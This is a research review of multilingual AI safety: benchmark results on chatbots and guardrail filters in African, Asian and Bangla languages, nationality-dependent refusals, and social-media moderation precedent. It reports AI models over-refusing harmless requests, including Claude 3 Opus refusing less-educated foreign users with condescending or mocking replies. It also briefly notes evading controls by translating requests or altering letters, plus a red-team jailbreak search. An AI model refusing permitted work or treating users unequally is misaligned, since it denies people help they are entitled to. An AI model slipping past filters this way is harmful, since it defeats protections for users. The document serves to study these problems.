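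Three native speakers labelled each request as safe or unsafe, and on average all three agreed on 98.8% of requests. Some of that agreement came after the organisers asked teams with low scores to review their work. Annotators had instructions to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, so few of the requests labelled safe should be borderline, which is an advantage over MSafeTemp. However, they judged the English text, then checked Google's translation and corrected it where it had changed the meaning. The requests may therefore still sound more like translated English than like something a native speaker would write.

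Azime and colleagues sent requests to ten models and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to grade the answers. It labeled unjustified refusals separately from incidental non-assistance, and did not count an answer as safe just because it was garbled. Human reviewers in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba agreed with 87% to 96% of its labels.

The judge also scored each answer for safety and for language quality, and the averages below run from 0 to 100.

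| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.1 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

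Models lose safety points for harmful help, for refusing harmless requests and for incoherent answers, so the safety score doesn't measure over-refusal alone. All ten models had a bigger gap between English and the African languages in language quality than in safety. This was true even of AfriqueQwen, which has had extra training on African languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 44 points lower on safety in the African languages than in English, and 66 points lower on quality.

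GPT-OSS looked very safe in the MSafeTemp results, even in the African languages, but some of that apparent safety may come from its poor command of those languages. AfriGuard suggests that GPT-OSS writes them so badly that it would struggle to give useful help of any kind.

Over-refusal rates understate how restrictive a model feels to users when it answers poorly in their language. Suppose a farmer near Kano asks in Hausa how long to wait after spraying before she picks her tomatoes. A refusal, a muddled paragraph, or a reply in English that she can't read would all leave her without an answer, but only the refusal would count towards the over-refusal rate. She may well conclude from any of them that the service won't help people like her. A fluent answer with the wrong waiting time could be worse.

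The cause matters to the company because relaxing the safety controls would reduce refusals but wouldn't help a model that can't write Hausa. Dahir's Somali test showed how large a problem weak language ability can be.

Lucas and colleagues are therefore right that speakers of many low-resource languages get less help. The 20-point drop they cite fits well with poor language ability as the explanation, because a model that writes a language badly will also follow instructions badly in it. The evidence that safety controls are to blame is much weaker. Azime and colleagues found that models often incidentally failed to help in the African languages. They also measured generally low refusal rates on the safe requests using an automated detector, but this result deserves less weight because the detector had no specific training on African languages and cut off long texts.

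### What is known about the leading models

Most of these figures come from open models, many of them small. AfriGuard's results for GPT-5.6 Luna are more encouraging, as its safety score in the African languages was only 2 points below its English score. However, the grader was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may give higher scores to models from its own family. The African score is also an average across ten languages, so it could hide a poor result in one of them, such as Wolof, which has hardly any text to train on.

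Some of the best evidence for extra blocking by a leading model was a by-product of choosing a model to act as judge. Azime and colleagues tried other models before settling on GPT-5.6 Sol, and some failed at the task. Claude Fable 5 failed to return a judgment, or its controls blocked one, on 40 of 370 safe items in African languages (10.8%), compared with 12 of 350 in English (3.4%). The researchers retried each blocked item up to three times, so a temporary technical fault is unlikely to explain the gap. A gap that large is also unlikely to be due to chance.

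This is the pattern that the Relevance Curse predicts, in a much stronger model than any in MSafeTemp. But the result doesn't show how often Fable 5 refuses ordinary questions. A judge receives a request along with another model's answer and long instructions about harm, all of which could trigger a classifier. Azime and colleagues also stopped the Fable 5 run early because so many judgments had failed, so the English and African-language items may not match exactly. The other two judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked no safe items in either group, though Gemini blocked 36.3% of the unsafe items in African languages and 5.2% in English.

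Developers publish some figures of their own in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, gives an over-refusal rate of 0% through the API and 0.34% on claude.ai, its chat website. These rates suggest that over-refusal is close to solved for the requests and languages Anthropic tested.

The card's figures are weak evidence about low-resource languages, because Anthropic pooled the results of seven languages, none of them African. If each language had the same number of requests and every refusal on claude.ai came from one language, the rate in that language would be about 2.4%. That would still be low, but the pooled figure would hide the gap between languages. The card's figures also aren't comparable with the 10.8% from AfriGuard, which used a different model version, task and set of languages.

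Lucas and colleagues want companies to publish attack success and false refusal rates for each language, along with each language's gap from English and the worst of those gaps. They note that developers don't routinely list the languages a model supports. The developer in Kano would need to know how often a model refuses harmless questions in Hausa and how often its Hausa answers are useful. She could measure both herself with a few hundred of her farmers' real questions, if she can pay for the API calls and find Hausa speakers to read the answers.

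## How do separate safety filters err across languages?

Some of the questions that the Kano developer's farmers ask might go unanswered because of a filter instead of the model. Filters make different mistakes from models, and they vary more between products. In low-resource languages, some miss most harmful text, others flag a large share of harmless text, and a few do both.

### From a score to a block

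A guardrail model is usually a small language model trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe. It typically scores a request by estimating the probability that the request is unsafe, and the company chooses the threshold for blocking.

The labels used to train filters can also be borderline. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had an AI model grade each training example ten times from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). They labelled examples with an average grade below 0.33 "safe", those above 0.66 "harmful", and those in between "sensitive". If six grades are 0.25 and four are 0.5, the average is 0.35 and the label is "sensitive". Changing one 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the average to 0.325 and changes the label to "safe". The researchers used these labels to train faster filters because grading everything ten times is too slow for live use.

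In this invented example, a company receives 10,000 requests in English and 10,000 in another language, and 1% of each are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful English requests and blocks 1% of the harmless ones. With the same threshold in the other language, it catches 70% of the harmful requests and blocks 5% of the harmless ones. The last two rows show what would happen if the company set a separate threshold for that language.

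| | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 99 |
| Other language, same threshold | 70 | 495 |
| Other language, threshold raised to match English on harmless requests | 44 | 99 |
| Other language, threshold lowered to match English on harmful requests | 95 | about 2,970 |

The last two rows assume that the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores don't fit these curves exactly, but the trade-off is the same. In this example, the scores overlap more in the second language, so no threshold can match both English rates. Using a single global threshold makes the problem harder, because any change made for the second language also changes the results in English.

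Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even a filter with a low false positive rate blocks many requests by mistake. In English, about half of the blocked requests are harmless (99 of 194). In the other language, 88% are harmless (495 of 565), and six times as many harmful requests get through than in English. At a service for farmers, probably far less than 1% of requests are harmful, in which case nearly everything its filter blocked would be harmless.

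### Tests in African languages

Azime and colleagues used the safe and unsafe requests in AfriGuard to test filters as well as chatbots. They scored each filter with a weighted F1, which rewards finding the unsafe requests without mislabelling the safe ones. AfriGuard has about as many safe requests as unsafe ones, so random guessing would score around 50%. Nearly half of the filters scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. Larger filters weren't necessarily better, since the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma beat the 27-billion-parameter one.

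Meta's Llama Guard models and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, erred mostly by missing harm, while the other guardrail models erred mostly by flagging safe text. If the developer in Kano replaced Llama Guard with one of those other models, her filter might miss less harm but flag more safe text.

Large commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds when Azime and colleagues asked them to do the same job. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was weaker than most, scoring about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model with extra training on African languages, reached 90.6%. A developer could therefore use a general model as a filter, but would have to pay for an extra call on every question.

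The guardrail models may be somewhat better than these scores suggest, because Azime and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, whereas developers train guardrail models on particular formats and rules. Llama Guard, for example, might do better with the format Meta designed for it. But the instructions were the same for English and African-language requests, so they don't obviously explain why the guardrail models did much worse in the African languages.

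Sorting harmful requests by type was harder for every model. The best commercial models averaged only 54% F1 across ten categories in the African languages, and the dedicated filters averaged 33% or less. A filter that acts only on certain topics could therefore detect that a Hausa request was dangerous but still let it through because it had put the request in the wrong category.

Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested filters in a way closer to how a developer might use them with her own rules. They started with questions that the Google-led Amplify Initiative had collected from health workers, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries. GPT-5 turned each question into a short set of rules for an AI assistant. Other models then wrote conversations in which the assistant either followed or broke the rules, and the filter had to decide whether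 the assistant had followed them.

The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is perfect. In the middle column, the rules are in English and the conversation is in one of ten African languages. A developer in Kano might well set up her filter this way.

| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
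| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (a general model) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

Most of the models did best in English. PolyGuard did slightly worse in English than in the African languages, and it also missed the largest share of violations there. The first four filters in the table use fixed definitions of what counts as unsafe, so they may miss an assistant's violation of a local rule in any language. That probably explains much of why they scored low in English.

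Neuwinger and colleagues used GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B to judge the answers in MSafeTemp. If it also struggles to recognise harmful answers in Hausa or Yoruba, the attack success rates for those languages are less certain than the English ones. Its score of 52.0 may understate how well it judged those answers, since a judge with English instructions is closer to the setup in the middle column.

Some of the fall in UbuntuGuard could come from the translations. Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and discarded translations that an automated check scored at 70% or below, but native speakers reviewed samples in only four languages. The results for individual languages are also uncertain. Models misclassified an average of 44% of the Nyanja conversations, compared with 24% in Swahili, but Nyanja had only 39 test items.

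### Tests in Asian languages

UbuntuGuard's F1 scores combine missed harm and false alarms. Tasawong and colleagues report false alarms separately, and they tested commercial filters and ones that anyone can download. The next table shows the percentage of safe requests that each filter flagged, followed by its F1 score for finding harmful ones.

| Filter | Safe flagged, English | Safe flagged, Tamil | Safe flagged, Burmese | F1, English | F1, Tamil | F1, Burmese |
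|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 21.4 | 0.0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 7.2 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 57.5 | 41.4 | 21.2 |
| Google Model Armor | 16.3 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 61.7 | 50.3 | 35.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 12.0 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 84.1 | 78.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 9.2 | 45.4 | 36.3 | 79.4 | 73.1 | 67.8 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 88.1 | 85.3 | 82.3 |

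OpenAI's Moderation API, the free filter the company recommends to developers, flagged nothing in Burmese. A developer in Yangon who relied on it would get no complaints about blocked questions and might conclude that it was working well. The commercial filters from Microsoft (Azure) and Google were also worse at detecting harmful content in Burmese, but their false positive rates hardly changed. In these three products, the main disadvantage for Burmese speakers was weaker protection.

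Llama Guard 4 had the opposite problem, flagging nearly half of the safe requests in Tamil, about five times its rate in English. The previous version, Llama Guard 3, had flagged only 11.2% in Tamil. A developer who upgraded and checked only English would have seen false positives fall from 12.0% to 9.2% and missed that they had quadrupled in Tamil. The problem didn't affect every non-English language, since Llama Guard 4 flagged just 8.0% of safe requests in Vietnamese.

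SEA-Guard, which Tasawong and colleagues trained for the region, treated the three languages almost equally and had the best F1 scores in the table. But it flagged about 30% of safe requests in each language, so users of all three still faced a strict filter.

Tasawong and colleagues also measured how well each filter's scores ranked harmful requests above safe ones, regardless of the threshold. On this measure, where 100 is perfect, OpenAI's filter fell only modestly, from 88.0 in English to 80.1 in Tagalog, but its F1 score fell from 68.1 to 36.0. The filter could still rank Tagalog requests fairly well, but its threshold was too high for them, so a lower one would probably help. In Burmese the ranking score was only 58.3, and a new threshold would help much less. OpenAI may have improved the filter since these tests, which were published in February 2026.

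Even in English, the filters were much worse at judging requests to write about culturally sensitive topics in Southeast Asia. OpenAI's filter had a ranking score of 95.3 on one set of English requests about the region and 45.5 on a set that asked for such content. These scores depend partly on how many requests in each set are harmful, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Still, the drop suggests that translating every request into English before filtering would leave many of the errors uncorrected.

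A filter can also treat the same language differently depending on the script. Many of the roughly 250 million Bangla speakers sometimes type it in Latin letters. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrail models on the same requests in Bangla and Latin script, using each model's official format.

| Filter | Unsafe missed, Bangla script | Unsafe missed, Latin script | Safe flagged, Bangla script | Safe flagged, Latin script |
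|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

When Bangla was written in Latin script rather than Bangla script, Llama Guard caught slightly more harm but flagged twenty times as many safe requests. IndicGuard, which covers ten Indian languages, flagged fewer safe requests but missed twice as much harm. PolyGuard missed more harm and flagged more safe requests. A company that set its filter's threshold using Bangla script could therefore flag too many safe requests or miss too much harm when people type Bangla in Latin letters.

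The missed-harm figures overstate the danger, because "unsafe" here includes insults that don't ask for anything dangerous. Even among the most severe requests, though, PolyGuard caught 83.8% of those in Bangla script but only 55.5% of those in Latin script.

The false positive figures, however, may be too low, because 576 of the 698 safe requests were polite customer support messages that Kabir and colleagues had made from product reviews. Such messages should be easy to recognise as safe. Llama Guard flagged about 138 of the 698 requests when they were written in Latin script. Only 122 requests came from other sources, so it must have flagged at least 16 of the customer support messages, and probably many more.

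Imperfect filters can still prevent a lot of harm. GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, complied with 44.2% of the harmful and severe requests in Bangla script without a filter, and 17.4% with IndicGuard in front of it. In Latin script the rate fell less, from 53.0% to 33.8%. But IndicGuard also blocked 63% of the merely offensive requests in Bangla script, which Kabir and colleagues thought a model should normally answer usefully.

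### Filters on current products

The filters on the leading chatbots are harder to study because outsiders usually see only the result. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, whose filters pass flagged requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, it reported that more than 95% of sessions overall involved no such fallback. It had tuned the filters cautiously to release the model sooner, and acknowledged that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic again accepts some false positives in return for a wider safety margin.

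The 95% figure is not a false positive rate, because the remaining sessions, fewer than 5%, include both mistakes and requests that the filters were right to catch. Anthropic also counted sessions across all topics, so the rate for a farmer asking about pesticides could be much higher, especially because Fable 5 at first sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

The figure is also a poor guide to languages with little traffic. If one session in a thousand were in Hausa and every one of them triggered a fallback, the overall rate would rise by only about a tenth of a percentage point. No major AI company appears to publish how often its filters block or divert requests in each language, or how many of those requests were harmless. Anthropic could probably work this out for Fable 5, because it keeps the model's traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives.

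Anthropic points out that a fallback is better than a refusal because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. But a mistaken fallback may do more harm in some languages than in others. If the weaker model writes English almost as well as Fable but Hausa noticeably worse, the same filter mistake would reduce the quality of the answer more for a Hausa speaker than for an English speaker.

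Before Anthropic released the filters, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a jailbreak that would work on any request. They didn't find one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one. The launch announcement doesn't mention which languages the testers used.

The best outside evidence about Fable 5 is still incidental. When Azime and colleagues tried it as a judge, it blocked or failed on about three times as large a share of safe items in African languages as in English. It also blocked or failed on 70.8% of unsafe items in African languages, compared with 62.9% in English. Fable 5 therefore seems to have been stricter with African-language text, while OpenAI's Moderation API was more lenient in Burmese. Two leading companies' controls may err in opposite directions, although a judging task doesn't represent ordinary use well.

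### The precedent of social media

Social media companies were using filters in many languages long before chatbots became popular. The best-documented case began in May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Palestinian groups, when Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by the platforms' owner, Meta, called for an independent investigation. Meta hired the consultancy BSR to conduct it, and Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) announced the results in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine*.

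BSR found that Meta had enforced its rules too strictly in Arabic and too loosely in Hebrew. BSR explained that the leniency in Hebrew was "largely due to the lack of a Hebrew classifier", as quoted by the free-expression network IFEX. Meta did have one for hostile speech in Arabic. According to the Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*, BSR linked the difference in enforcement to Meta's policies on designated foreign terrorist organisations. BSR found unintentional bias but no intentional bias.

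Human mistakes made the errors worse. A worker at one of Meta's contractors put #AlAqsa on a block list, which hid the hashtag from search results. The worker blocked it because a designated group, the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, has a similar name, but Al-Aqsa is also one of the holiest mosques in Islam. The Intercept (2022) quotes BSR's finding that Meta may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. When reviewers wrongly removed posts, the users received "false" strikes, which made their other posts less visible.

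A shortage of text doesn't easily explain the errors in this case. Arabic is among the best-resourced languages on Joshi and colleagues' scale, yet it was Arabic speakers' posts that Meta removed too often. Meta's choice of what to build a classifier for mattered at least as much as the amount of text. But people often post in dialects, which have much less text than standard Arabic. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) attributes many errors in the Maghrebi dialects of North Africa to inadequate training data and a poor grasp of cultural nuance.

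CDT later compared Maghrebi Arabic with Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, a group of indigenous South American languages with about 10 million speakers. For *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) drew on interviews and a survey of 562 frequent social media users. They found that companies often had moderators from one country review posts from a whole region, including posts in dialects the moderators didn't speak, which led to many errors.

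Quechua speakers were among the users most worried about wrongful removals, which some saw as an attempt to silence them. Yet some also chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often left Quechua unmoderated. This resembles translating a request to get past a chatbot's controls, though these users were trying to avoid moderation they considered unfair. Users of the other languages got around filters by changing letters, using emojis or avoiding certain words. The survey records people's experiences and opinions, so it can't show how often the platforms made mistakes.

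For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who work on detecting harmful content in the same four languages. They, too, concluded that good filters are hard to build both because data is scarce and because of social and political factors.

In November 2024, after CDT's Maghrebi study came out, Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and sends the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. In its final update on the review, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, including four it was already following before the review. It has decided not to act further on four others, including recommendations to give users a more specific explanation when they receive a strike and to track how much content attacks particular groups, such as Muslims or Jews.

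BSR could compare Arabic with Hebrew because it had access to Meta's staff and enforcement data. It examined individual moderation cases in both languages, along with decisions by human reviewers and automated systems. Researchers who test chatbot filters from outside have no comparable access. Meta expects the dialect system to reduce errors, but even its update omits the most useful figures, the error rates for Arabic before and after the change.

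## Do refusals depend on where the user comes from?

A farmer near Kano who writes to a chatbot in good English avoids most of the problems that come with writing in Hausa. But her name, a question about prices in naira or the developer's instructions may still reveal that she is Nigerian. Researchers have tested whether such details affect refusals by keeping a request the same and changing who seems to be asking or whom the request is about. These changes affect how often some models refuse. But the best-known result concerns a model from early 2024, and in the largest recent test the effect seems more closely related to a country's politics than to its poverty.

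### Alexei from Russia and Jimmy from Texas

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short biography before multiple-choice questions in English. They used 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions.

One invented user, Alexei, comes from a small Russian village and writes broken English. Another, Jimmy, is a native English speaker from a small town in Texas. Both had little schooling and love fishing and old cars. The educated users include a neuroscientist from Boston and an astrophysicist from Mumbai whose English is imperfect. As a control, each model also answered the questions with no user biography.

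The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model chose none of the answers, which the researchers counted as a refusal.

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

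Claude refused users who were both foreign and less educated more often than users with no biography, but neither trait made much difference alone. The other two models refused users with both traits slightly less often than users with no biography.

Some of Claude's refusals look like mistakes caused by its safety training. When a question about which bombs release more of their energy as heat came with a biography of a less-educated Russian user, Claude declined to discuss weapons and suggested talking about fishing or folk music. When the question came without a biography, it answered "nuclear". Claude also refused to answer questions about anatomy, drugs and the 9/11 attacks for less-educated users from Iran or Russia.

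Other refusals had little to do with preventing misuse. Claude told one user that a question seemed too technical for someone with his experience of village life. When asked about investing, it replied in broken English that people "in my village" didn't worry about such things, as if it were playing the person in the biography. MIT News reports that Claude's language was condescending or mocking in 43.7% of the refusals to less-educated users. That is bad treatment whatever the cause, but some of the refusals counted in the 10.9% probably came from role-play rather than a safety control.

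Alexei's biography also changes his country and his English at the same time. In another experiment, the researchers tried to isolate education by writing one pair of biographies for the United States and one for Iran. The biographies in each pair had very similar wording and differed only in level of education. Claude answered 91.7% of the science questions correctly for a less-educated American and 69.3% for a less-educated Iranian. For educated users, the scores were nearly equal (94.1% and 94.8%). So the country seems to have affected Claude's scores for users with little schooling, though the American and Iranian biographies may also have differed in their English. These scores count refusals and wrong answers together, so they don't show how much of the 22-point gap came from refusals.

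The effect varied by country. In another set of biographies, Claude's scores for less-educated users were about 92% for Americans, 84% for Chinese users and 80% for Iranians. For educated Chinese users, it scored at least as high as in the control, to within a fraction of a point.

The conference version of the study (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) covers the same three models, all released in the first half of 2024, so the evidence is older than the publication date suggests. The study belongs with other early work, such as *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), which found that ChatGPT's refusals varied with a simulated user's ethnicity.

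### Does it still happen?

The closest test of recent models is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which covers 24 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. It mainly measures whether models help people gain power or take it from others. It also includes 192 control requests that shift no power but that a cautious model might decline, such as a request to explain how a type of scam works.

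The requests were in English. The system prompt, the instructions given to a model before the user's message, stated the user's country. Each request also mentioned the nationality of the person or group it was about. The researchers used a statistical model to separate the effect of the user's country from the effect of the nationality mentioned in the request.

On the control requests, the odds of refusal were 1.37 times as high for users from China as for users from the United States (95% interval 1.23 to 1.52). For requests in which the user would gain something at nobody's expense, the ratio was 1.47. Most users would notice a smaller difference than these ratios suggest. If a model refused users from the United States 20% of the time on a borderline request, a ratio of 1.37 would mean it refused users from China about 26% of the time. If it refused users from the United States 2% of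 the time, the rate for users from China would be about 2.7%.

Martorell and colleagues also grouped other countries by their ties to the United States and China. Users from countries aligned with China, including Niger, Mali, Sudan and Zimbabwe, were refused about as often as users from China. Refusal rates for neutral countries, including Tunisia and Papua New Guinea, were close to the rate for the United States. A user in Niger might therefore be refused slightly more often than one in Papua New Guinea, but the study didn't estimate rates for individual countries. Nigeria wasn't in any of the groups.

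The China-aligned countries are also poorer, less democratic and more often under sanctions than the US-aligned ones, so this comparison can't cleanly separate the effect of politics from that of poverty. But poverty alone seems unlikely to explain the difference, because China is an upper-middle-income country and its users were refused more often than those from a neutral group that includes several poorer countries.

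Simply mentioning nationalities may also affect refusals. The average refusal rate for the control requests rose from 20.3% when no countries were stated to 24.7% when they were. The researchers added the user's country and the other party's nationality at the same time, so we can't tell which caused the rise.

These models ran with reasoning switched off, and turning it on reduced refusals in a preliminary check on eight of them. The requests were also chosen to elicit refusals, so the effect on ordinary questions, such as a farmer's question about tomatoes, should be much smaller, if there is any.

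PowerBench didn't vary the user's education or level of English, so it can't confirm or refute the finding that Claude 3 Opus refused more often only when the user was both foreign and less educated. Someone would need to give Alexei's biography to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra to find out whether that has changed.

### Requests about people from other countries

A user's origin can also matter indirectly, because people often ask about their own country and neighbours. If a model is more likely to refuse any request that mentions Ethiopians, Ethiopians will probably be refused most often.

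There is good evidence that refusals vary with the nationality named in a request. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, took 800 requests for abusive text and changed only the group being attacked. They compared 21 nationalities on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. Requests for text attacking Americans, Canadians and French people were consistently among the least refused. Those targeting Mexicans were among the three most refused in every model, and those targeting Ethiopians were among the more often refused in Llama and Gemini.

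In this test, more refusals meant better protection, so Ethiopians were better protected than Americans. But the same caution is a burden when a request is legitimate. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) asked three small models about everyday situations, such as renting a room to someone with a mental health condition, and made the person either American or North Korean. Llama 3.1 8B refused 20 of 60 prompts about Americans and 43 of 60 about North Koreans. When the questions concerned practical decisions, such as whether to help someone get housing, it refused 33 about Americans and 58 about North Koreans. Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral's model refused none. North Korea is an extreme case, so these results are weak evidence of how models treat people from Nigeria or Malawi.

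The study also shows how a bias test can miss this problem. Testers often discard refusals before scoring the remaining answers for hostile language. When Kashif and colleagues included the refusals, most of the scoring tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones made the North Koreans look better treated, because a polite refusal contains nothing hostile. A filter that looked only for "can't" with a straight apostrophe would also have missed twenty of Llama's refusals to North Korean prompts, which used a curly one. The measured ratio between the two nationalities would then have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

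Other results don't form a consistent ranking of countries. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the small model DeepSeek-R1 7B refused 46% of logic questions with Indian names but 87% of those with Japanese names. If poverty were driving refusals, one would expect the reverse. On politically sensitive content, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found no difference in refusal patterns between the countries concerned.

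Refusals often depend more on the model than on nationality. In *From Anger to Joy* (2025), models took on the identities of people from different countries. Llama 3.2 refused more often for some countries, including North Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan, while GPT-4o mini never refused. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested personas based on race, religion and other traits, and likewise found that false refusals depended mainly on the model. Black and White personas both raised the refusal rate considerably, so some models may be reacting to any mention of race.

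### Rewriting hate speech

Suppose a volunteer moderator in Accra asks a model to rewrite an abusive post about Nigerians as a polite complaint. Refusing would be a mistake, because her request isn't hateful even though the post is.

In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) gave nine models this task, using three English collections of toxic posts. Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% (Qwen3 30B on one collection) to 32.5% (Mixtral on another). These rates include answers that completed the task but added a lecture, so they overstate how often the moderator would have gone without help.

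Posts about nationality were the most over-represented among the refusals, with a ratio of 1.63. If such posts made up 10% of the collection, they would make up about 16% of the refusals. The ratio was 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. The ratios don't adjust for toxicity. The models were more likely to refuse toxic posts, so they may have refused posts about nationality more often partly because those posts were more toxic.

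Im and colleagues then tested five models in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. The models refused less often in most of these languages than in English. In Chinese, GPT-4o mini refused 0.44% of the time. Spanish was the exception, with Gemma 2 9B refusing more than 40% of the time.

Here, a moderator working in English would often have faced more wrongful refusals than one working in Chinese. That doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that companies build their controls for English and everyone else suffers more wrongful refusals. The comparison isn't exact, because the posts were different in each language and the Chinese ones may have been milder.

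Another experiment addresses part of that objection. GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 11.78% of the posts in one English collection. When the researchers translated the same posts into Chinese, asked the model to rewrite them and translated the results back, it refused 1.09%. The translator may have softened some insults, but the content was otherwise the same.

The most likely explanation is that the models recognise abuse more readily in English and so wrongly refuse more requests that contain it. Im and colleagues suspect that refusal rates are low in Chinese because the models fail to detect toxicity. If so, a model that helps a Chinese moderator may also miss Chinese text that it ought to refuse. English speakers would get better protection but more wrongful refusals. Several open models showed a similar pattern for harmless requests in African languages. However, none of the languages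 in the study is low-resource, so it can't confirm that the pattern extends to Hausa.

### Would the model know?

All these experiments put the relevant nationality in the prompt. How far the results apply to ordinary users depends on how often models get information about where users come from, and nobody seems to have published that figure. Few people introduce themselves the way Alexei does before asking a science question, but many give smaller clues, such as a town or a currency.

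ChatGPT's memory feature could make such clues last, because it keeps personal details from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. Poole-Dayan and colleagues consider it the closest real equivalent of the biographies they used. They also cite research showing that models can infer a user's age and education from writing style, so a user might not need to state either. They discuss a field test by Wang, Ho and Koyejo in which people entered questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, and performance generally fell when the model had personal information. That test makes it more plausible that stored profiles affect answers, but it didn't compare users from different backgrounds.

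Location data could have the same effect if the model sees it. OpenAI and Anthropic use location to enforce their country lists, but they may not pass a user's country to the model with each question. If an app does include the user's country, its prompt will look much like PowerBench's. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to users it has flagged as high risk. This could make refusals vary by country too, though there is no public evidence that it flags people from some countries more than others.

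Developers may reveal where users come from more often than users do themselves. If the developer in Kano tells the model that it is advising farmers in northern Nigeria, she reveals roughly where all of them live. She has good reason to tell it, because its advice on planting dates or pesticide rules would otherwise be worse.

Martorell and colleagues point out that users could exploit these differences by claiming an identity that models refuse less. A student in Harare who suspected that "Zimbabwe" was causing refusals could leave the word out of her question, but she couldn't do much about a location line that the app added without showing her.

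## Why does safety training in English carry over unevenly?

Developers do most of their safety training in English, and a model's refusals carry over well to some languages and badly to others. Lucas and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which scores responses during training. They report that it does no better than chance in low-resource languages, though this result comes from one small experiment. Studies of what happens inside models suggest another explanation, that a harmful request in a low-resource language often produces a signal that is detectable but too weak to trigger a refusal.

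### Three stages of training

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of general text. About 93% of the text used to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was English, according to Lucas and colleagues. A model trained on little Hausa text interprets Hausa requests poorly when the later stages of training begin.

The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Few such examples exist in Hausa, so developers must translate English ones or hope that training on the English ones carries over to Hausa.

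The third stage is preference training. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model to score answers. The developer then adjusts the main model so that its answers score higher. In a low-resource language, the reward model has few comparisons to learn from, and it usually starts from a language model that performs poorly in that language.

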